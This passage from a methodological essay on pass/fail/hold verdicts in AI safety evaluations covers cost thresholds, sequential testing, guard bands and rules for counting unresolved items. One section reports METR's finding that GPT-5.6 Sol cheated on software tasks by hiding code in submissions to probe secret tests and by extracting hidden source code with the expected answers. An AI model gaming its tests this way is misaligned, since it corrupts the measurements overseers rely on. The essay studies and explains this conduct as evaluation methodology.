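A single figure for h leaves out two things reviewers should check. The first is whether the model is already in use. Before release, a hold mostly causes delay, but a hold on a live model leaves users exposed while the team investigates. Suppose holding a live model causes a loss of 1 if it is sound and 5 if it isn't. The same comparison then gives boundaries of about 0.06 and 0.375, instead of 0.05 and 0.75. A reviewer who puts *p* at 0.50 should therefore hold an unreleased model but fail a live one.

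The other is whether the next step can change the decision. The basic rule treats h as the whole cost of holding, which assumes that the next step always reveals the truth. If the next step is right only 90% of the time, whether the model should pass or fail, then at *p* = 0.10 the remaining mistakes add 0.56 to the expected cost. A hold with a delay cost of 1 then has a total expected cost of 1.56, which is still less than the 2 for passing. But if the next step is certain to reveal nothing, the reviewer incurs the delay cost of 1 and then passes the model anyway at an expected cost of 2, so such a hold always costs more than deciding now.

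### A hold that means "keep testing"

For some packets, the next step is another run. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a rule for when to stop testing. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or makes one more observation.

Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a method in which the investigator chooses two rates to tell apart and an acceptable risk of each wrong decision. The method doesn't require a starting value for *p*. It was most commonly used to accept or reject a batch of goods.

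Suppose a company can live with an agent that oversteps in 1% of runs but not with one that oversteps in 5%, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. The tester keeps track of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at a 5% breach rate than at 1%. It starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each breach multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The model fails if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19. Until then, the verdict is a hold and the tester does another run. (These limits are approximate, but they keep the error rates close to 5%.)

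An agent passes after 72 clean runs in a row. One early breach doesn't fail it but raises the number of clean runs it needs to 111. Each further breach adds about 39 more, provided that the ratio stays below 19. Two breaches in the first eight runs fail the agent, because they multiply the ratio by 25 and six or fewer clean runs aren't enough to bring it back below 19.

A test with a fixed number of runs needs 181 runs to meet the same error limits and allows up to four breaches. The sequential test is often much shorter. An agent with a true breach rate of 1% has about a 48% chance of completing the first 72 runs without a breach and passing at that point, while an agent with a true rate of 5% has about a 2.5% chance.

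Testing can drag on for agents in the middle, with a breach rate of about 2.5%, because the evidence from clean runs and breaches cancels out on average. An older method from factory inspection limits how long testing lasts. *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article on the method's history, describes how Dodge and Romig proposed in 1929 that inspectors take a second sample from a batch only if the first was equivocal. According to *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, a set of university course notes, inspectors using a two-stage plan always decide after the second sample. An AI team could likewise allow one extension and state in advance which verdict applies if the result is still unclear.

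The file-server agent from the first section had 200 clean runs and one disputed deletion. It would pass this test even if the deletion counted as a breach, so Irene could only justify a fail by rejecting the 1% tolerance. Somebody has to decide whether that tolerance is acceptable before testing starts.

Wald's limits also fit the cost rule. If a reviewer starts with even odds between the two rates, a likelihood ratio of 1/19 brings *p* down to 0.05, the boundary for passing when a hold cost 1. But a reviewer who started at nine to one in favour of the 5% rate would still put *p* at about 0.32 after the same 72 clean runs, and should hold.

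The runs also have to be independent. Kaur points out that test-writers often produce prompts in families of close variants, which tend to succeed or fail together. If each family has ten prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 72 clean runs carry about as much information as 38 independent ones.

### When clean runs cannot end a hold

Rates of 1% and 5% are easy to tell apart. Safety teams often worry about much rarer events, for which a reviewer can keep testing without ever getting near a pass.

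Kaur calls the limit an *evidential ceiling*: the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an elevated risk and an acceptable one, within a fixed testing budget. For a clean test of *n* runs, the odds of the worse rate shrink by a factor of

((1 − worse rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

When both rates are tiny, the fraction is so close to 1 that even a large *n* has little effect. Relabelling or aggregating the same results can't raise the ceiling.

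Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds, wants *p* down to 0.05, and is comparing a worrying breach rate with one half its size. By Kaur's formula:

| Worrying rate | Clean runs needed to reach *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 585 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 59,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 589,000 |

For the rarest harm in the table, a perfect result on Kaur's full budget of 100,000 runs would lower *p* only from 0.50 to 0.38. With boundaries at 0.05 and 0.75, the verdict would be a hold both before and after the test.

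The costs push the requirement up further. Kaur considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as a hundred times as costly as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, that regulator needs 915 clean runs if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. (This version has no hold. The regulator either releases the model or delays it.)

When harms are rare, a single harmful output also shifts the odds far more than a clean result does. AdvBench is a public benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result on all 520 lowers the odds of that rate by about a quarter of one percent, while one harmful output nearly doubles them. That output still wouldn't justify a fail under the boundaries used here, because doubling odds of 1:1 raises *p* only to about 0.67.

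Kaur suggests looking for a procedure that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply, instead of doing more runs. For example, a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke the harmful behaviour, might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds by the same amount when the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

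To measure how often its method brings out a dangerous ability, a team needs a reference model that definitely has that ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Teams can also mislead themselves by counting every attempt as a separate trial. When an expert tries a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the last, the whole series is one trial.

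Another option is a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline outputs. This makes the event graders are looking for more common, so finding none is stronger evidence. The requirement then has to cover borderline outputs too, or the evidence won't be about the question the reviewer has to decide.

### How a hold changes disagreements

Reviewers who use the same boundaries can still disagree because they read the evidence slightly differently. A simple model shows how much difference a hold makes.

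In this model, each packet has a position on a scale where 0 means the evidence is perfectly balanced, positive numbers mean it favours a fail and negative numbers mean it favours a pass. Each reviewer sees the packet's true position plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On a two-verdict form, reviewers fail every packet they read as above 0 and pass the rest. On a three-verdict form, they pass packets they read as below −1, fail those they read as above +1 and hold the rest.

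| True position of the packet | Two verdicts: same verdict | Two verdicts: contradiction | Three verdicts: same verdict | Three verdicts: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (balanced) | 50% | 50% | 52% | 5% |
| 1 (leans towards a fail) | 73% | 27% | 48% | 2% |
| 2 (fairly clear fail) | 96% | 4% | 73% | 0.2% |

On the balanced packet, adding a hold option barely changes how often two reviewers give the same verdict. But contradictions fall from 50% to 5%, because they now occur only when the reviewers misread the packet by a wide margin in opposite directions. In another 43% of cases, one reviewer chooses hold and the other chooses pass or fail.

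Adding a hold lowers exact agreement on the packets that lean one way, from 73% to 48% in one case and from 96% to 73% in the other, because reviewers can now fall on either side of a second boundary. Anyone who looked only at raw agreement would conclude that the hold had made the reviewers worse, and unweighted kappa wouldn't correct this, since it counts all disagreements alike. Whether it is worth accepting more disagreement about holding to get fewer contradictions between pass and fail depends on the consequences of each. It is worthwhile if a disagreement about holding leads to ten more runs and a contradiction leads to a wrongly released model.

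Choosing the boundaries that give the highest agreement would be a mistake. Moving them out to −2 and +2 raises exact agreement on the balanced packet to 91%, but only because each reviewer then holds it about 95% of the time. The model also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary of the logs, they can make the same large mistake, and a hold range won't reveal it.

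### Guard bands in measurement laboratories

Calibration laboratories face a similar problem when a reading falls close to a limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains how they handle it.

A laboratory can pass every item whose reading is inside the limit, which ILAC calls simple acceptance. An item that reads exactly on the limit has a 50% chance of actually being over it. To reduce that risk, the laboratory can set a stricter limit for passing, and the gap between the two limits is called the *guard band*. If the guard band is as wide as the measurement's 95% uncertainty, an accepted item has less than a 2.5% chance of being out of specification. If it is one and a half times as wide, the chance is below 0.16%.

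A manual from Fluke, which makes calibration equipment, gives an example in which the specification allows an error of 350 nanoamps and the uncertainty is 55 nanoamps. A measured error below 295 is a pass and one above 405 is a fail. The international standard ISO 14253-1 treats everything in between as indeterminate. Some organisations instead call 295 to 350 a conditional pass and 350 to 405 a conditional fail.

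The same arithmetic works for a breach rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and an agent breaches the requirement in 14 of 400 runs. The measured rate is 3.5%, plus or minus about 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be above 5%. Under ILAC's four-way rule, this result is a conditional pass.

A conditional pass differs from a hold because it doesn't come with a next step. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly gives no rules for what to do after an inconclusive result. Kiwa, a testing and certification company, reduces the four bands to two by marking a conditional pass as "Accepted" with an asterisk and a conditional fail as failed. That's reasonable if the customer knows what the asterisk means, but somebody copying the result into a release summary could easily leave it out.

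Guard bands are usually the same width on both sides of the limit, but under the cost rule the right widths can differ. Simple acceptance passes an item whenever *p* is below 0.5, which only makes sense if a wrong pass and a wrong fail cost the same. If a wrong pass costs 20, a wrong fail 4 and a hold 1, the hold range should extend about 0.8 times the uncertainty below the limit but only about 0.3 times above it, assuming normal measurement errors and no other information about the item.

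A hold also avoids a problem with two-verdict rules. According to the international guide on the subject, quoted by ILAC, a two-verdict rule always raises the producer's risk when it lowers the consumer's. If a laboratory tightens the limit for passing and has no third verdict, some good items fail. With a hold, it can tighten the limit for passing without changing the limit for failing.

ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same reading can pass under one guard band and fail under another. AI reviewers have even more reason to agree on the rule first, since anyone who has seen the results can choose the boundary that gives the verdict they want. Guard bands don't work for doubts that nobody can express as a measurement uncertainty, such as the doubt about "unauthorised".

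### Can anyone state these numbers?

The cost rule requires a probability and three costs, and most reviewers couldn't honestly supply any of them. Kaur, whose formulas need similar inputs, concedes that published estimates of harm rates are sparse and calls the paper's own starting figures "defensible rather than authoritative". The cost of a wrong pass can be even harder to estimate. For a model that might help somebody build a weapon, two sensible people's estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. Writing a guess down as 0.10 doesn't make it more accurate, but it may make other people trust it more.

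The cost of a hold is often one of the easier numbers to find, because it is an ordinary expense. *Learning with Rejection*, a paper on programs that may decline to answer, gives the examples of further medical tests and transferring a caller to a human representative. An evaluation team can likewise look up the cost of ten more runs or an hour of a second reviewer's time.

A team can also set the boundaries with fewer numbers. Wald's test doesn't require a starting probability. Chow offered an alternative that doesn't require rating how bad errors and rejections are. It fixes the share of characters the machine may reject and minimizes errors on the rest. A team with 1,000 transcripts could let its reviewers hold the 50 they are least sure about. This works well for verdicts on individual items, but not for a single verdict on a whole model, because there is no batch to choose from.

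Where the numbers do matter, ranges are often enough to show what a dispute is about. Suppose Ruth and Tom, who disagreed about the ten missing logs, both accept that a wrong pass would be 10 to 40 times as bad as a hold, and a wrong fail 3 to 6 times as bad. The pass boundary is then between 0.025 and 0.10, and the fail boundary between 0.67 and 0.83. Ruth puts the chance of a hidden breach at 0.002 to 0.02, which is below the whole range for the pass boundary, so she should pass the model. Tom puts it at 0.15 to 0.40, which is between the two ranges, so he should hold. They can stop arguing about how bad a delay would be and check when the storage fault happened.

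If Ruth and Tom had both said 0.05 to 0.08, the evidence wouldn't explain their disagreement. Ruth might think a wrong pass is 5 to 10 times as bad as a hold, which puts her boundary at 0.10 or higher, while Tom thinks it is 50 to 100 times as bad, which puts his at 0.02 or lower. They would then disagree about the consequences of releasing the agent, and reviewers aren't necessarily the right people to settle that.

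A verdict also implies something about how the reviewer weighs the possible outcomes, even if they never say so. Someone who passes a packet while admitting that *p* is at least 0.10 has in effect claimed that a wrong pass is at most ten times as bad as a hold, and a colleague can ask whether they believe that.

Reviewers should report *p*, or a range for it, and whoever owns the requirement should set the losses beforehand. Laboratories already work in a similar way. ILAC leaves the choice of rule to the recipient of the result, because the recipient bears the risk of a wrong result. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a developer who releases an unsafe model may bear only a small part of the harm. If the developer sets F by its own likely losses, F will be too low and the boundary for passing will be too high. A regulator or an outside evaluator would have to add the harm to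 others.

Ranges are least useful for rare catastrophes. If *p* could be anything from one in a million to one in ten, and F is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, the ranges will straddle the pass boundary and reviewers won't be able to use the rule to choose between a pass and a hold. Testing may not narrow the ranges enough, because of the ceiling Kaur describes. Some developers then act as if the danger were present. Reviewers should record this as a choice about how much risk to accept instead of reporting a high *p*.

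## What a hold means and how it is counted

Tom held the file-server agent because ten logs were missing. Another reviewer could hold the same agent because nobody had defined "unauthorised". A table of verdicts would show two identical holds, although each needs a different next step. An analyst calculating a pass rate also has to decide how to count the holds, and that choice can determine whether a model meets its target.

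### Five reasons for a hold

A reviewer could hold the file-server agent for any of these reasons:

- The reviewer needs more evidence, such as the ten missing logs.
- The test is invalid. Suppose most of the simulated servers contained no backups. The agent then had no chance to delete any, so someone has to rebuild the test.
- The requirement is unclear, as with the word "unauthorised".
- Someone else has to decide. The reviewer may understand the logs but not know whether the customer's contract lets anyone delete backups, which is a question for a lawyer.
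- The agent is acceptable under a condition. The reviewer would pass it if it asked for confirmation before deleting a backup.

A reviewer who names a condition already knows what the agent needs to pass. If the developer has to add the confirmation step before release, the verdict is a hold, and the developer's next task is to add it and test again. If the developer may release the agent now to customers who switch deletion off, the verdict is a pass on a narrower requirement. Calling that verdict a hold understates what the reviewer has decided, but calling it a plain pass is worse because the condition can get lost, like the asterisk on Kiwa's "Accepted".

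### How published verdict sets divide the holds

Software can act on a hold only if its designers have defined it, so automated review systems offer some of the clearest definitions.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a tool that consultants use to decide whether a client should release a new version of a question-answering system. Such a system looks up documents and bases its answers on them. The tool runs a set of checks on each test case, some of them with an AI judge, and returns one of four verdicts:

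- *not evaluable* if no check produced a result
- *block* if the answer failed a critical check, such as one for leaked personal data
- *manual review* if it failed any other check that counts towards the decision
- *promote* if none of these applies.

A further rule combines these item-level verdicts into one for the whole version. A single blocked case blocks the version. If no case is blocked, a single case marked "manual review" or "not evaluable" sends the version to a consultant, unless every case is not evaluable, in which case the version is too. A version with missing evidence is therefore never promoted.

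The AI judge is supposed to return scores between 0 and 1. If it returns anything else, apart from tiny rounding errors, the tool marks the check as failed and sends the case to manual review. Zeloni and colleagues chose not to record a zero in these cases, because a broken judge would then look the same as a terrible answer. Weak answers also go to manual review, so the consultant has to read the recorded reason to know whether to fix the answer or the judge.

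*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) draws the boundary according to who is responsible for the problem. In its system, an agent does a job and a separate program, the *gate*, checks the result. A *pass* means that the result meets the gate's condition, a *reject* means that it doesn't, and *incapacity* means that the gate could not determine whether it does. The agent can try again after a reject, but the run stops after incapacity.

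Suppose the gate cannot read a data file. If the agent was supposed to write that file, the fault is in its work, so the gate should reject the work and let the agent fix it. If the file is the gate's own reference data, which the agent isn't allowed to change, another attempt can't help. The gate can tell these cases apart by checking the designer's existing list of files the agent may not change. Inspecting the file isn't enough, because its contents may be identical in both cases.

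An empty submission is therefore never a case of incapacity. Having nothing to check is a finding about the agent's work, and the gate should normally reject the submission. The exception is a gate whose condition an empty submission satisfies. For example, a blank page passes a check for invented citations. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates with this kind of fault in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review.

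The exception matters for AI safety because many safety requirements are prohibitions. An agent that does nothing takes no unauthorised actions, so an empty run meets the file-server requirement. A company that wants to fail such runs needs to also require the agent to attempt the job.

The responsibility rule also assumes that the agent can't touch the evaluator's files. Tom chose hold because nobody had confirmed this for the missing logs.

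*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in a scientific paper against the literature and, where possible, by running the paper's code. Two of its verdicts, *questioned* and *unverified*, work like holds. A claim is *questioned* if the paper's authors could resolve the doubt, or if the evidence on each side is equally strong. It is *unverified* if there is too little evidence for any conclusion. A claim is *supported* if the evidence is sufficient, and *flawed* if the system finds a problem that no reasonable explanation would remove.

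Each verdict comes with advice. For a questioned claim, the report gives the reviewer a question to put to the authors, and for an unverified claim, it lists the missing materials. The distinction is useful because the two verdicts lead to different actions. People also seem able to apply the labels fairly consistently. Two annotators labelled 500 claims with a kappa of 0.757, although that figure doesn't show how often they confused "questioned" with "unverified".

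The table shows where each reason for a hold would go in the three systems.

| Reason for the hold | Zeloni and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence needed | Not evaluable | No separate verdict | Unverified |
| Invalid test | Manual review, if the judge's output is malformed | Incapacity, if the gate's own files are faulty | Unverified, if no valid evidence remains |
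| Unclear requirement | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |
| Someone else must decide | Manual review | No separate verdict | Questioned, if the authors could answer |
| Acceptable under a condition | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |

None of the three has a verdict for an unclear requirement. Designers of automated checks have to turn the requirement into thresholds, code or instructions before the system runs, so they are supposed to have settled its meaning by then. Human reviewers often receive a sentence like "The model must not take unauthorised actions" and discover halfway through the packet that its meaning is unclear.

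### One hold or several

A form for human reviewers could offer all five reasons as separate verdicts. Each case would then reach the right person faster, and a manager could quickly see that, say, 12 of 15 holds came from one undefined word. Reviewers would also find it harder to use a hold to avoid thinking about the packet.

The main difficulty is that the reasons overlap. The file-server packet has missing logs and an undefined word, so a reviewer limited to one verdict has to leave out one of these problems. Two reviewers could agree on both problems but choose different verdicts, and so count as disagreeing. Zeloni and colleagues avoid this by ranking their verdicts, so that a block outranks a manual review. That works for software, but a reviewer who finds two reasons to hold should record both, because resolving one won't end the hold.

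A single hold verdict with four required fields is better for most human reviews. Tom's could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | More evidence needed: ten of 211 logs are missing |
| Owner | The engineer who runs the test server |
| Next step | Compare the time of the storage fault with the times of the ten runs, then recover the logs or repeat the runs |
| Deadline | Five working days, after which the team repeats the ten runs anyway |

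Reviewers should choose the reason for a hold from a short fixed list, because free text alone is hard to count. They should be able to choose more than one reason and add a sentence of explanation. The owner should be a person or a role, since nobody feels responsible for a hold assigned to "the team". The deadline needs a default outcome in case nobody acts. Otherwise the hold can delay a release indefinitely, or people can forget it and release anyway.

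This format takes reviewers an extra minute or two per hold, which could make them avoid holds in a long batch of easy transcripts. Separate verdicts make more sense for such a batch, provided that each one leads to a different action. If two verdicts lead to the same action, separating them only adds another boundary for reviewers to disagree about.

### Three pass rates from the same verdicts

Suppose reviewers judge 100 transcripts and give 60 passes, 25 fails and 15 holds. The pass rate depends on what the analyst does with the holds.

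| Treatment of the holds | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as fails | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count them as passes | 75 / 100 | 75% |
| Drop them | 60 / 85 | 71% |

If the target is 70%, the model misses it under the first treatment and meets it under the other two. All three rates are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Reviewers passed 60% of all transcripts, passed or held 75% of them, and passed 71% of the ones they didn't hold.

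The 60% and 75% are also the limits for the final result. However the 15 holds turn out, the pass rate on these transcripts will end up between those figures, as long as reviewers don't revise their other verdicts. The model will meet the 70% target once ten holds have become passes and will miss it once six have become fails. Until then the model-level verdict should itself be a hold, and the reviewers know exactly how much work might settle it. (The limits cover only these 100 transcripts, so a claim about the model's behaviour in general has sampling error as well.)

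Dropping the holds assumes that the held transcripts would pass at the same rate as the rest, which means about 11 of the 15. That is often too generous, because reviewers tend to hold the difficult cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues had this problem when they tested their gates on 233 deliberately damaged files, all of which a good gate should have rejected. The gates returned 84 as "not judged", partly because some of them wrongly reported incapacity for empty or malformed work. The calculation excluded those 84 files. Seven of the agent set-ups produced only incapacity results, and the error rate among the remaining files looked perfect.

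*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes the same weakness in AI judges that answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" about each statement in a text. If the analyst drops the unsure answers, a text can get an inflated score or no score. In an extreme case, a text with three yeses and 97 unsures would score 100%.

Some systems instead give an unsure answer a weight of 0.5, which is only a convention, like the weights in weighted kappa. In the example with 15 holds, this gives a pass rate of 67.5%. The text with 97 unsures would score 51.5%, almost the same as a text with 51 clear yeses and 49 clear noes, although a reviewer knows far more about the second text.

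Counting holds as fails is the cautious choice for a release decision, but it can make a fault in the test look like a fault in the model. Zeloni and colleagues' tool compares two versions by their promote rates, so a manual review counts against a version just as a block does. Suppose the old version gets 90 promotes in 100 cases and the new one gets 80. Of the new version's other 20 cases, ten have real problems and ten got malformed scores from the AI judge. The tool calculates the probability that the new version's true promote rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. Here it is about 0.91, above the default limit of 0.8 for a block. If an analyst drops the ten malformed cases, the probability falls to about 0.34, which this comparison treats as a promote. Either way, nobody knows whether those ten answers were good until someone fixes the judge and scores them again.

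### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Counting unresolved items as failures makes a model look safer on a test of dangerous capabilities, where failure is the reassuring result, so the rule isn't always cautious. An evaluation published in June 2026 shows how large this effect can be.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without help, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The result is a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

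GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task rules out. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect this rate, so the model may not be responsible for all of it.

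When a model cheats on a task, it gets the answer without doing the work, so nobody knows whether it could have solved the task legitimately. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
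| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval of 5 to 40 hours is misleading by itself because it reflects only the uncertainty that remains after someone has decided to count cheating as failure. It contains neither of the other two estimates.

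Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Time horizon estimates depend heavily on such tasks, because a model that completes nearly every one-hour task could have a horizon of ten hours or a thousand. Without those results, the estimate relies on extrapolating from shorter tasks, and its upper limit becomes 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

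METR wrote that none of the three was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it didn't choose one. It still reached a conclusion about the model, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

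This was a sensible way to deal with an inconclusive test, but the evidence behind the conclusion has weaknesses. The other scores came from the developer, and a trend is least helpful when the worry is that a model has jumped ahead of it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

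The same attempts can justify a different verdict on another requirement. If the requirement is "The model must not exploit faults in its test environment", each confirmed case of cheating is a clear fail. METR listed cheating among the model's undesirable tendencies. An evaluator who excludes these attempts from the capability estimate should keep them in the packet for the conduct review.

### Half credit and full credit

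The counting rule can change a measure of agreement as much as it changes a score. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The researchers scored VERDICT and its rivals on 552 pairs of patients and trials, using a panel of five AI judges as the reference. One clinician then checked the panel on 32 pairs, most chosen because at least one of two systems had disagreed with the panel.

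The clinician first judged the pairs without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with them on 17. After reading the panel's reasoning on the other 15, the clinician changed four verdicts to match the panel, kept one and marked ten as ambiguous, meaning that both readings were clinically defensible.

| Treatment of the ten ambiguous pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa on the 32 pairs | Kappa reweighted to all 552 pairs |
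|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit: count as agreement | 96.9% | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.89 to 1.00) |
| Half credit: count as half agreement | 81.3% | 0.63 | 0.67 (0.18 to 0.93) |

To give ambiguous pairs half credit, the researchers randomly assigned each one to agreement or disagreement, calculated kappa, and averaged the results over 10,000 repetitions. The reweighting corrects for the large share of disputed pairs in the sample.

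The paper gives no figure that counts the ten ambiguous pairs as disagreements, on the grounds that the clinician's written comments accepted the panel's reading as defensible every time. That is a fair objection to treating all ten as panel errors. But the clinician also found the opposite reading defensible, and giving the panel full credit ignores this. Counting the ten as disagreements would give a raw agreement of 65.6% and a kappa of about 0.31 on the 32 pairs. Readers could reasonably want these figures as a lower limit, especially since the clinician had just read several arguments for the panel's side and none chosen specifically for the other.

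The paper is also inconsistent about which result is the main one. Half credit is the headline statistic in the description of the method, but in the results table full credit has that label and half credit is a cross-check. A reader could therefore take either 0.67 or 0.97 as the main result.

Whether a hold gets full or half credit makes almost no difference to the comparison between systems, though. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, VERDICT's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, is 0.902 with full credit and 0.900 with half credit, and it scores higher than its nearest rival either way. The ten ambiguous pairs make up nearly a third of the audit but less than 2% of the 552 pairs used to compare the systems. The counting rule therefore matters most when unresolved items are a large share of the evidence.

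More reviews of the same kind might not have resolved the ten pairs, because most depended on how to treat a patient's record that doesn't mention a requirement. A literal reading of such a record doesn't show that the patient is eligible. But the panel treated its task as preliminary screening, where staff can check the missing fact at the first visit. One of the clinician's comments was "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit", which is a conditional pass. A single ruling on how to treat such records could settle most or all of these pairs, and would be more useful than choosing between full and half credit.

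### Separate denominators

Unresolved items can also be recorded by type instead of all being forced into one rate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested whether an AI system helped doctors write better treatment plans. They scored each plan only on the applicable requirements that specialists had written for that patient. They recorded "not applicable", "not assessable" and "technically missing" separately, and each analysis used its own denominator.

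The study also had a joint test of nine conditions. A plan failed if it missed any condition that applied, and was *indeterminate* if the judges' ratings produced no complete majority. Of 2,250 plans, 13 were indeterminate. Doctors with the AI system's help met the joint test in 70.2% of plans, compared with 61.3% for doctors who had only reference material. Each group wrote 750 plans, so even if all 13 indeterminate plans belonged to one group, they could change its rate by less than two percentage points. Because the study reported this number, readers can see that the way indeterminate plans were counted couldn't have produced the difference.

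Separate denominators are harder to summarise, and they give some control over the score to whoever decides what counts as "not applicable". An evaluator who can apply that label after seeing a bad result can raise the score as easily as one who drops holds. Wang and colleagues limited this with fixed scoring rules.

A rate with a narrow denominator also needs a second rate alongside it. Yue and colleagues measure *false support*, the share of flawed or questioned claims that a system wrongly labels as supported. A system could score a perfect 0% by marking every claim as unverified, so they also report *coverage*, the share of truly supported claims that the system labels as supported. That system's coverage would be 0%. FactReview has less than half the false support of its closest rival on that measure (6.8% compared with 15.3%), and its coverage is about four points lower (77.6% compared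 with 81.7%). Neither rate includes claims whose correct label is "unverified", so wrongly labeling one of these as supported lowers only a system's overall accuracy.

### Rules that default to reject

Some evaluators count anything unclear as a reject. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) studied how six versions of AI review systems reviewed 24 accepted and 24 rejected scientific papers. Four versions gave no explicit recommendation, so a program inferred one from the text and chose "reject" if the review was ambiguous.

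Jin then had two other AI models read the reviews without this default. For one system running on GPT-4o, the original program found that the reviews matched the official decision on 62% of accepted papers. The figure was 100% with one model and 92% with the other when they judged the tone of the reviews, and 83% after a human settled selected disputed cases. The default may not account for the whole difference, because the models reading the reviews also changed. Another system stated its decisions explicitly and rejected nearly every paper. It scored between 0% and 4% under every method, so the default made little difference to its results.

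A default to reject makes sense as a rule for release because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. It is a poor rule for measurement because it makes a careful review that lists strengths and weaknesses indistinguishable from a hostile one, and readers of the final figures can't tell how many rejects were based on any evidence. A company can apply the default when deciding whether to release a model and still publish the number of holds.

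### Choices to fix before the results arrive

As with a guard band, the owner of the requirement should settle the counting rules before anyone sees the results. The rules should cover:

- which items belong in the denominator, and who may rule that an item doesn't apply
- what makes a run invalid, including a definition of cheating and a rule for empty outputs
- how unresolved items count for each requirement, and which direction is the cautious one
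- which rate is the headline, and which others the report will include
- how large a share of holds is too large for any single rate
- what happens to a hold that is still open at its deadline.

The report should always give the numbers of passes, fails and holds. If the results under the most lenient and the strictest rules fall on opposite sides of the target, the evaluator should report that the test hasn't settled the question.

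Some problems, like the faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, are found only after an evaluation has been run. When this happens, someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide which items to remove, and the evaluator should publish the results with and without them. A rule fixed in advance can also prove inadequate. METR followed its standard method for handling cheating but still told readers not to rely on the 11.3-hour figure.

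## How answer options change reviewers' agreement

The answer options limit which opinions reviewers can record, before any rule for counting holds applies. Suppose the form for the file-server agent offers only pass and fail. Tom, who wanted to hold, has to pick one, and his choice depends on what he tends to do when he can't decide. On such a form, two reviewers can give opposite answers despite having the same doubts, or the same answer despite having quite different views.

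### One verdict or every reasonable verdict

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, work out how this affects measures of agreement. They use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases in which one person considers more than one rating reasonable. For example, a rater might find a comment toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another.

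One way to ask for a rating is *forced choice*, in which the rater selects exactly one option. Another is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. If the options are pass and fail, the possible response sets are pass alone, fail alone, and both.

A reviewer who would mark two options has to drop one under forced choice. The paper describes this step with a *translation matrix*. For each response set (the options a reviewer would mark if allowed several), the matrix gives the probability that the reviewer picks each option when only one is allowed.

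forced-choice distribution = translation matrix × response-set distribution

Reviewers who accept only one verdict will give that verdict, so with two options the equation reduces to:

share choosing pass = share accepting only pass + (share accepting both × chance that this group picks pass)

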